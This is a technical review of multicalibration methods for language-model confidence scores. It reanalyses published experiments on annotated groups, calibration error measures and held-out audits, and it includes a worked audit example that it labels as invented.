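### Exam topics in 2024

Detommaso and colleagues report only one experiment with annotated groups. They had a language model sort MMLU questions by topic, fitted the scores on the resulting groups, and then measured gASCE on MMLU's 16 official topics. Each result is an average over four models from 2022 and 2023, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

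The comparison includes three methods that use groups and two that don't. Histogram binning rounds the scores and replaces each rounded score with the fraction of answers at that score that are correct. Linear scaling fits one shift and one slope for all cases. The last column is the unweighted average over all 16 topics.

| Method | Uses groups? | Law | Religion | Miscellaneous | All 16 topics |
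|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.1263 | 0.0888 | 0.0257 | 0.0906 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.0477 | 0.0330 | 0.0349 | 0.0323 |
| Linear scaling | No | 0.0096 | 0.0678 | 0.0322 | 0.0272 |
| Basic patching | Yes | 0.0422 | 0.0808 | 0.0204 | 0.0413 |
| Logistic regression on groups | Yes | 0.0096 | 0.0674 | 0.0321 | 0.0272 |
| Iterative grouped linear binning | Yes | 0.0085 | 0.0643 | 0.0300 | 0.0232 |

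Iterative grouped linear binning has the lowest error on 10 of the 16 topics. On law, it cuts the typical error from 36 percentage points to 9. Detommaso and colleagues conclude that the methods using self-annotated groups substantially outperform the methods that aim only for ordinary calibration.

Most of the results in the table don't support that conclusion. Histogram binning, which uses no groups, beats basic patching on 11 of the 16 topics. The errors from regression on groups and linear scaling differ by at most 0.0004 on any topic. If linear scaling had left one topic's scores five points too high on average, and the annotated groups had picked out that topic, the regression would have lowered its gASCE by about 0.0025, roughly six times the largest difference between the two methods.

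On average, linear scaling alone achieves 94% of the reduction that iterative grouped linear binning does. The grouped method is ahead on all 16 topics, so the remaining 6% is probably not due to chance. But this advantage may come from correcting high and low scores separately, which linear scaling can't do, rather than from the groups. The paper doesn't test the grouped method with a single group of all cases, which would have isolated the effect of the annotations.

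The method also beats histogram binning on 12 of the 16 topics, but much of its average lead comes from ethics, law and medicine. On those three, histogram binning's standard deviation across models exceeds its mean, so one model probably did very badly. On the other 13 topics, the method averages 0.0259 and histogram binning 0.0265.

Contrary to the caption, the methods don't always improve on the uncorrected scores. On miscellaneous questions, every method except basic patching increased the error, including iterative grouped linear binning, which raised it from 0.0257 to 0.0300. On history, linear scaling and the regression were very slightly worse than no correction. These two subjects had the lowest errors to begin with, so a correction that suited the rest of the exam could easily harm them.

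It is hard to tell why the annotations added so little. The models' errors may have differed little between topics once the overall score was right, or the models may have sorted the questions badly. Detommaso and colleagues report neither how often the annotated topic matched the official one nor scores fitted on the official topics, which would have shown how much any mislabelling affected the results. Newer models would probably sort the questions better.

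The paper's main comparison of squared error and accuracy used clusters of similar text as groups, not annotations. Even then, grouping helped only a little. Iterative grouped linear binning lowered mean squared error by at most 2.6% compared with histogram binning, and it did slightly worse on OpenBookQA.

The choice of initial score mattered more than the groups. On MMLU, iterative grouped linear binning reached a mean squared error of 0.225 when it started from P(True), while linear scaling without groups reached 0.208 when it started from the probability of the chosen option.

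### Written reasoning in 2026

Questions about written reasoning give much stronger results. Fedorova and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and short-answer questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They fitted scores by basic patching, first on topic clusters alone and then with extra groups defined by Gemma4-31B's answers to the ten reasoning questions. The table shows the mean squared error on 14,609 held-out cases, where "No groups" means histogram binning.

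| Question set | Answers correct | No correction | No groups | Topics | Topics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the error by 11.3%, 15.0%, 12.4% and 4.5% compared with topics alone.

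One example from MMLU shows where the improvement comes from. Among computer-security questions with a topic-adjusted score between 0.7 and 0.8, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the score looked calibrated. But only 50.0% of the final answers were correct when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 responses, even though the average score was about 76% in both groups.

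The percentages imply that 34 of the 87 responses had considered several answers and 53 had not. Giving the two groups separate scores would lower the mean squared error across all 87 from about 0.19 to 0.15. The 41-point gap between the groups is more than four standard errors, but the researchers presumably picked a striking example from many combinations of topic, question and score.

The procedure has one group for computer-security questions and another for questions on any topic whose reasoning includes several plausible answers, but no group for only the questions in both. It can still correct the error on those questions because the same pattern recurs in other topics. In six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues plotted, histogram binning gave scores that were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't.

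The reasoning groups mainly help to tell good answers from bad ones within a topic. They did little to improve calibration on the topics, as the average gASCE across topics went from 0.008 to 0.010 on MMLU and from 0.015 to 0.014 on MMLU-Pro.

The initial score, Qwen3-8B's own estimate P(True), left a lot of room for improvement. A constant score of 0.833, the model's overall accuracy on MMLU, would have a mean squared error of 0.139. Histogram binning of P(True) reached 0.137, so P(True) contained almost no usable information about which answers were right. One likely reason is that the model saw only the question and its final answer when estimating.

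Part of the gain may therefore come simply from having a model read the reasoning. Fedorova and colleagues considered giving the reasoning to the initial scorer instead. They preferred groups partly because groups keep the topics calibrated and work with any initial score. Those are good reasons, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches, so a scorer that reads the reasoning might achieve much of the same improvement.

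### Which model should annotate?

The main results use an annotator about four times the size of the model it was annotating. The table gives the mean squared error after Fedorova and colleagues added groups to the topics, using this annotator, either of the two smaller ones they tried, or text features, which need no annotator.

| Source of the reasoning groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
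|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B, on its own reasoning | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.170 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| Length and word counts | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.113 |

Self-annotation lowered the error by roughly 5% to 9% compared with topics alone. On the first three question sets, that was only 40% to 70% of the reduction Gemma4-31B achieved. On PopQA, the three annotators performed almost equally well.

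In the last row, counting words did about as well as using Qwen3-8B's replies on three of the four question sets, and it takes almost no computation. Self-annotation did clearly better only on PopQA. The word counts had an advantage, though, because their cut-offs were chosen using correctness labels.

When Gemma4-31B was the annotator, fitting on the reasoning groups alone improved calibration across topics on all four question sets, even though the procedure didn't use the topics. But the average topic error was slightly higher than with histogram binning on MMLU (0.013 against 0.011) and MMLU-Pro (0.030 against 0.027) when Qwen3-8B was its own annotator.

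These results don't show whether a model has more information about its own errors than another model does. Gemma4-31B differs from Qwen3-8B in size and family, and Qwen3-4B is smaller. All three annotators also read only the written reasoning, so Qwen3-8B had little chance to use any other information it might have about itself.

A proper test would have two models of similar ability answer the same questions, then have each annotate both sets of answers. If self-knowledge matters, each model's groups should be more useful for its own answers than for the other's. None of the multicalibration experiments described here has that design. The 2024 paper doesn't make clear whether each model annotated its own questions.

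Having a model annotate its own answers could help or hurt. The model might detect signs of doubt in its own writing that another model would miss. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own, and the same tendency could affect their annotations.

Fedorova and colleagues note that their method needs consistent labels, but they report no check of consistency, such as labeling the same reasoning twice, comparing the three annotators' replies case by case, or having people check a sample. Running the annotators at temperature zero doesn't show whether rewording the questions would change the groups.

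### Other question sets and another task

The reasoning groups also helped when the calibration cases came from a different source than the test cases. Fedorova and colleagues fitted scores on each of the four question sets and tested them on the other three, with Gemma4-31B as the annotator. In all twelve combinations, topic and reasoning groups together had a lower squared error than topics alone. In eleven of them, reasoning groups alone had an even lower error.

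Scores fitted on MMLU topics had a mean squared error of 0.468 on PopQA, worse than the 0.382 of the uncorrected scores. With only the reasoning groups, the error was 0.245. A topic cluster built from exam questions may not suit trivia about obscure people, while "retracts an earlier claim" means the same thing for both kinds of question.

Even with the reasoning groups, it isn't safe to skip new labels when moving to a new dataset. Scores fitted on PopQA, where 21% of answers were right, were far too low for MMLU, where 83% were right. The uncorrected scores had an error of 0.233 on MMLU, and every correction raised it, to 0.432 with topic groups, 0.240 with reasoning groups and 0.269 with both.

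The choice of questions mattered in a test on safety, where Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether a stored reply to a user was unsafe and people's safety labels replaced correctness labels. Adding the ten original reasoning questions to the topics lowered the squared error only from 0.107 to 0.106. Five new questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the reply could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102. They also raised the gASCE of the worst topic from 0.062 to 0.106, but the standard errors were about 0.02, so that increase could be partly chance.

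### Groups from known facts about the answer

Annotation is unnecessary when software can determine the groups. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) grouped programs by language, length and complexity. Three models wrote ten solutions to each problem, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests. The initial score was inverse perplexity over the whole output, including any written reasoning.

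Iterative grouped linear binning beat histogram binning in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, language was the most useful kind of group and complexity the least, perhaps because complexity overlaps with length. The gain was especially large for Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs, where a logistic correction without groups left a gASCE of 0.250 (a typical error of 50 percentage points) and the grouped method lowered it to 0.036.

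The largest gain may be less impressive than it looks. Grouping cut the squared error by 69% compared with histogram binning for OpenAI's GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, but Campos and colleagues explain elsewhere that this model mostly failed by producing no usable code. A group for short code would include many of those failures, and a user could spot them without a confidence score.

The next table compares the studies on a common scale, using values calculated from their published results. Each range covers a study's question sets and, for code, its models.

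| Groups | Reduction in mean squared error compared with histogram binning |
|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues: clusters of similar text | −0.1% to 2.6% |
| Fedorova and colleagues: topic clusters | 7% to 23% |
| The same clusters plus Qwen3-8B's replies about its own reasoning | 11% to 27% |
| The same clusters plus Gemma4-31B's replies | 18% to 26% |
| Campos and colleagues: language, length and complexity | 4% to 69% |

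The studies used different models and initial scores, so we can't use the ranges to rank the kinds of groups. The ranges do show that groups defined by a model's own answers have no general advantage over groups that are easier to get.

### Why basic patching did badly

In the code study, basic patching did worse than histogram binning in seven of eight combinations, much as in the 2024 paper. The results look more like the procedure stopped too soon than like it overfit, although both papers describe the method as prone to overfitting.

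Campos and colleagues used 20 score bins and a tolerance of 1/20, or 0.05. At that tolerance, the procedure could stop while the typical error was still 22 percentage points in a group containing all cases, or 32 points in a group containing half of them.

Classification accuracy supports this explanation. It measures how often a score of at least 0.5 goes with a correct answer and a lower score with a wrong one. In two of the eight combinations, accuracy was the same before and after basic patching, at 61.3% and 83.1%. In the 2024 paper, when the initial score was inverse perplexity, average accuracy and its spread across models were also unchanged to four decimal places on MMLU, OpenBookQA and MathQA. Overfitting would have introduced new errors, but these scores had apparently hardly changed.

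In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) found the standard stopping rule too conservative and kept patching until results on the calibration sample stopped improving. In the 2026 reasoning study, basic patching did about as well as iterative grouped linear binning. The poor results of 2024 are therefore weak evidence against grouping itself.

### Biographies, question clusters and judges

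Liu and Wu split biographies written by language models into separate claims, scored each claim, and grouped the claims by facts about the person described, such as gender. Ordinary calibration worked well over the whole dataset but failed in some of these groups. Adding the group information improved calibration within the groups and over the whole dataset.

Manggala and colleagues measured calibration error within the same cells of similar questions and answers that they had used for fitting. In four tests on MMLU, the average absolute gap between score and accuracy was 0.53 to 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. A logistic correction without cells lowered it to 0.20 to 0.26, and the best method with cells to 0.15 to 0.18. As in the 2024 experiment, the correction without groups accounted for most of the reduction. The test also favored grouping more than the 2024 one, which used one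 set of groups for fitting and another for measurement.

The system in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* comes close to self-annotation but doesn't use yes-or-no questions to define groups. The same model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, judged which of two answers people would prefer and supplied the embeddings in which the procedure searched for groups. The median reduction in error was about 64% for groups based on the answers' position, 60% for length and 46% for model family.

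The judge's accuracy also rose, by about 4.6 percentage points on average over five datasets and from 63% to 69% on PKU. Calibration can change a choice only by moving the score across 0.5. Suppose it does this for 10% of the pairs and gives each new choice a 60% probability of being right. If those probabilities are calibrated, accuracy on these pairs rises from 40% to 60%, which raises overall accuracy by two percentage points.

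## Checking the guarantee on held-out cases

Exam results don't show whether a provider's scores are right for its own users, so the provider has to test the scores on labelled cases that weren't used to fit them or choose the annotation questions. A single test can show that a score is wrong but not why, and different causes need different repairs. A four-step audit distinguishes most of these causes.

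1. Draw a random sample of recent cases, label the answers, and measure calibration in each annotated group. Annotate the cases exactly as the live system does, with the same model version, wording, settings, batching and voting.
2. Send the same annotation queries again for the same cases and count how many replies change.
3. Have people decide, for a random part of the sample, which cases really belong to each group. Measure the annotation error, then measure calibration on the true groups.
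4. Repeat step one after any change to a model or a prompt.

Step one tests the property that the proof establishes. The flips in step two don't harm calibration if they were equally common during fitting, so the provider also needs the flip rate for the calibration sample. Step three covers what the proof does not establish.

### Why a perfect score seems to have errors

Suppose a score of 0.7 is exactly right for a certain kind of case, and the audit sample contains 50 such cases. On average 35 answers will be correct, but the share correct varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065. The squared gap between the score and the measured share therefore averages 0.0042, although the true gap is zero. Squared gaps are never negative, so chance errors at different score values add up instead of cancelling.

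In a group of *n* cases, a score value *p* with *k* cases has a weight of *k*/*n* and a squared gap due to chance that averages *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. The *k* cancels, so each value adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the gASCE, however few cases it has. The table shows the total for a perfect score, using 0.21 for *p*(1 − *p*) throughout.

| Cases in the group | 1 score value | 10 score values | 20 score values |
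|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

With 50 cases and 20 values, a perfect score seems to have a typical error of 29 percentage points.

The multicalibration tolerance applies to gASCE multiplied by the group's share of all cases, so the inflation no longer depends on group size. It equals the number of score values times 0.21, divided by the size of the whole audit sample. For 20 values and 1,000 cases, the inflation is 0.0042, so a perfectly calibrated score would nearly fail a tolerance of 0.005.

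This inflation probably affects the published results on MMLU topics. Detommaso and colleagues found that the largest errors remaining after iterative grouped linear binning were on religion (0.064) and engineering (0.052). MMLU has fewer than 200 questions on each, so a 20% test split leaves fewer than 40. If the scores took ten values, chance alone would add about 0.06 to the measured error. The inflation is smaller for a method that produces fewer distinct scores, so on such topics it can look better than an equally well calibrated method that produces more.

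*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) analyses a correction from older work in meteorology. For each score value, it subtracts *y*(1 − *y*)/(*k* − 1) from the squared gap, where *y* is the measured share of correct answers among the *k* answers with that score. If 32 of the 50 answers are correct, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0047, which leaves −0.0011. A negative result means that the gap is smaller than chance would typically produce. With *B* score values, the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to √*B* with the correction and *B* without it.

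Merging score values into wider bins also reduces the noise, but it lets errors within a bin cancel. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the same paper found that 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, although the real error was at least twice that.

### Adding up errors in order of score

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins altogether. For each group, their measure works as follows:

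1. Sort the group's cases by score.
2. Go through them in order, keeping a running total of label minus score, and divide the total by the number of cases.
3. Take the range of the running total, its highest value minus its lowest, counting the starting value of zero.
4. Divide the range by the noise expected under perfect calibration, √(sum of *f*(1 − *f*)) / *n*, where *f* is each case's score.

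The multicalibration error is the largest ratio among the groups. In *Kuiper's metric of calibration*, Tygert equivalently describes the range as the largest total error, in either direction, over any interval of scores. Choosing the worst interval limits how much positive and negative errors can cancel.

Of the earlier 200 mathematics questions, half have a score of 0.5 and half have 0.9, with 70 correct answers in each half. The average score equals the accuracy, 0.7, so a test of average bias detects no error. But the running total rises by 20 over the first half and falls by 20 over the second. Dividing by 200 gives a range of 0.10. The noise is √(100 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.09) / 200 = 0.029, so the ratio of range to noise is 3.4.

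Even a perfectly calibrated score has a ratio above zero. In a large group, its running total behaves like a random walk, whose range averages about 1.6 noise units. Dividing by the noise puts small and large groups on the same scale. When Guy and colleagues left this weighting out, the measure became noisy.

Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics*, part of the open-source MCGrad package, implements the measure and converts each ratio to a p-value, the probability of a ratio at least that large under perfect calibration. Its documentation suggests that a ratio above 2 is a sign of miscalibration. But by the code's formula, a perfectly calibrated score produces a ratio above 2 about 18% of the time, and the usual 5% significance level corresponds to a ratio of 2.5.

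The code doesn't adjust the p-value for testing many groups. Meta expects the adjustment to be small because the groups it generates overlap heavily. Groups defined by annotation questions on separate topics may hardly overlap. With twenty independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, a perfect score would fail at least one test 64% of the time. Dividing the 5% level by twenty to correct for this raises the cutoff to about 3.4.

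Meta also reports a minimum detectable error of five noise units, which is useful for planning. If a group's scores are all ten points too high, the error reaches five noise units at about 525 cases.

Many cases share the same patched score, and the code adds up errors case by case, so the order of tied cases affects the range. For example, 50 perfectly calibrated cases at 0.7 can produce a ratio of 3.2 if the file lists the 35 correct answers before the 15 wrong ones. Shuffling the tied cases, or reading the running total only after the last case in each tie, prevents this.

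Ties have misled researchers who used another measure. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a preliminary analysis found significant differences in calibration between groups of people. These differences came from how the software sorted tied scores into bins. A corrected calculation cut every group's measured error by a factor of two to four, and none of the differences remained significant.

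Neither gASCE nor the cumulative measure measures how much the scores would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, prove that no finite sample can measure that distance in general. In their example, the distance is either zero or more than 0.2, depending on the exact true probability for one kind of case, which a sample can only estimate. A finite sample can be used to estimate the worst group's error, weighted by group size, but they also show that this error can be small even when any much better scores would be very different from the current ones.

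### An audit of medical and legal questions

In this invented example, a provider audits 5,000 recent cases, and people check the true topic of 2,000 of them. The table has four calibration tests, so a cutoff of 3 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

| | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| **Step one: annotated group** | | |
| Cases | 500 | 300 |
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Correct answers | 79.2% | 62.0% |
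| Cumulative error, in noise units | 1.4 (pass) | 5.2 (fail) |
| **Step two: repeated queries** | | |
| Replies that changed | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| **Step three: true group, 2,000 cases checked** | | |
| Cases | 250 | 120 |
| Members the annotator missed | 70 | 6 |
| Other cases it included | 20 | 6 |
| Annotation error | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Average score | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correct answers | 70.8% | 61.7% |
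| Cumulative error, in noise units | 4.5 (fail) | 3.4 (fail) |

The scores are right for the medical questions that the annotator recognises. The 70 it missed have an average score of 0.86, but only half their answers are correct. They account for 10 of the 11 points by which scores on all true medical questions are too high. The missed questions might use everyday words, such as asking whether a toddler can have a second spoonful of something.

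Refitting with the same annotations would change almost nothing, because the annotated group is already calibrated. The provider needs a better annotator, as in the earlier example of ambiguous questions. It can read the 70 missed questions, reword the annotation question, annotate the calibration sample again and refit. It then needs newly checked cases for the next audit, because the new wording may suit those 70 questions better than others.

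In the legal group, by contrast, the annotator finds nearly all the legal questions, but the scores on those questions are 13 points too high. The provider should first compare old and new replies to stored cases, as described earlier, to see whether the annotator or the query procedure has changed. If either has changed, the provider should restore the old version or refit.

If the replies are stable, the next thing to check is whether the legal scores were already 13 points too high in the calibration sample. A tolerance of 0.005 allows a typical error of 29 points in a group with 6% of the cases, so the procedure could have stopped without correcting a 13-point error. If the error was already there, the audit doesn't contradict the theorem, and the fix is to use a smaller tolerance.

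If the scores were right on the calibration sample, the provider can test them on labelled cases from the same period that were not used for fitting. An error there suggests overfitting, which the provider can address with more data or fewer patches. If the error appears only in recent cases, either the users' questions or the model's answers have changed, and the provider should refit on recent labels. A repair that works for the annotated legal group should also work for nearly all questions that are truly legal, because the two groups are almost the same.

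Some errors may be in groups that nobody thought to ask about. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, describes a test by Feng and colleagues that searches the audit data for miscalibrated subgroups instead of checking a fixed list. Such a search might find that scores are too high on short questions about children, before anyone has labelled which questions are medical. It can only find groups that can be identified from the recorded features.

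### Auditing again and again

A provider may want to keep testing as labels arrive between changes to the model or prompt, but repeating an ordinary test each week causes false alarms. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking a p-value as data accumulate will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

The tests work like a series of bets and remain valid whenever the auditor stops. In the simplest version, applied to the legal group, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that answers with a score of 0.75 are right only 65% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the money by 0.65/0.75 ≈ 0.87, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. If the score is right, the average multiplier is 0.75 × (0.65/0.75) + 0.25 × (0.35/0.25) = 1, so the bet makes no money on average.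 The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20.

With the 62% accuracy in the table, the money would typically reach 20 units after about 77 legal questions. The auditor can stop there instead of labelling all 300. This bet detects only scores that are too high, so the auditor needs a second bet in the other direction to find scores that are too low.

### What a pass supports

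If the provider had stopped after step one, it would have had 500 cases in which medical scores looked right to within a point. Those cases support only the claim that, among questions this annotator calls medical when queried this way, the average score is within about four points of the accuracy. They don't support the same claim about all medical questions, where scores are 11 points too high in this example. The other 4,500 cases include many medical questions, but the provider can't identify them from step one.

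Bharti and colleagues state that no method can guarantee multicalibration on true groups without data on true membership. Their bound depends on the annotation error, which someone has to measure against true labels. In the medical group, an annotation error of 4.5% would still allow a gap of 36 points, because true medical questions are only 12.5% of cases. For legal questions, even an annotation error of 0.6% would allow a gap of ten points after the annotated group had been repaired.

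Zhou and colleagues caution that a targeted set of tests can prove that a system isn't robust but can't prove that it is. Even if the provider completes all the steps, a hospital that buys the system would need to repeat step three on its own patients' questions, because the annotator may miss more of them, or different ones, than it missed in the provider's sample.
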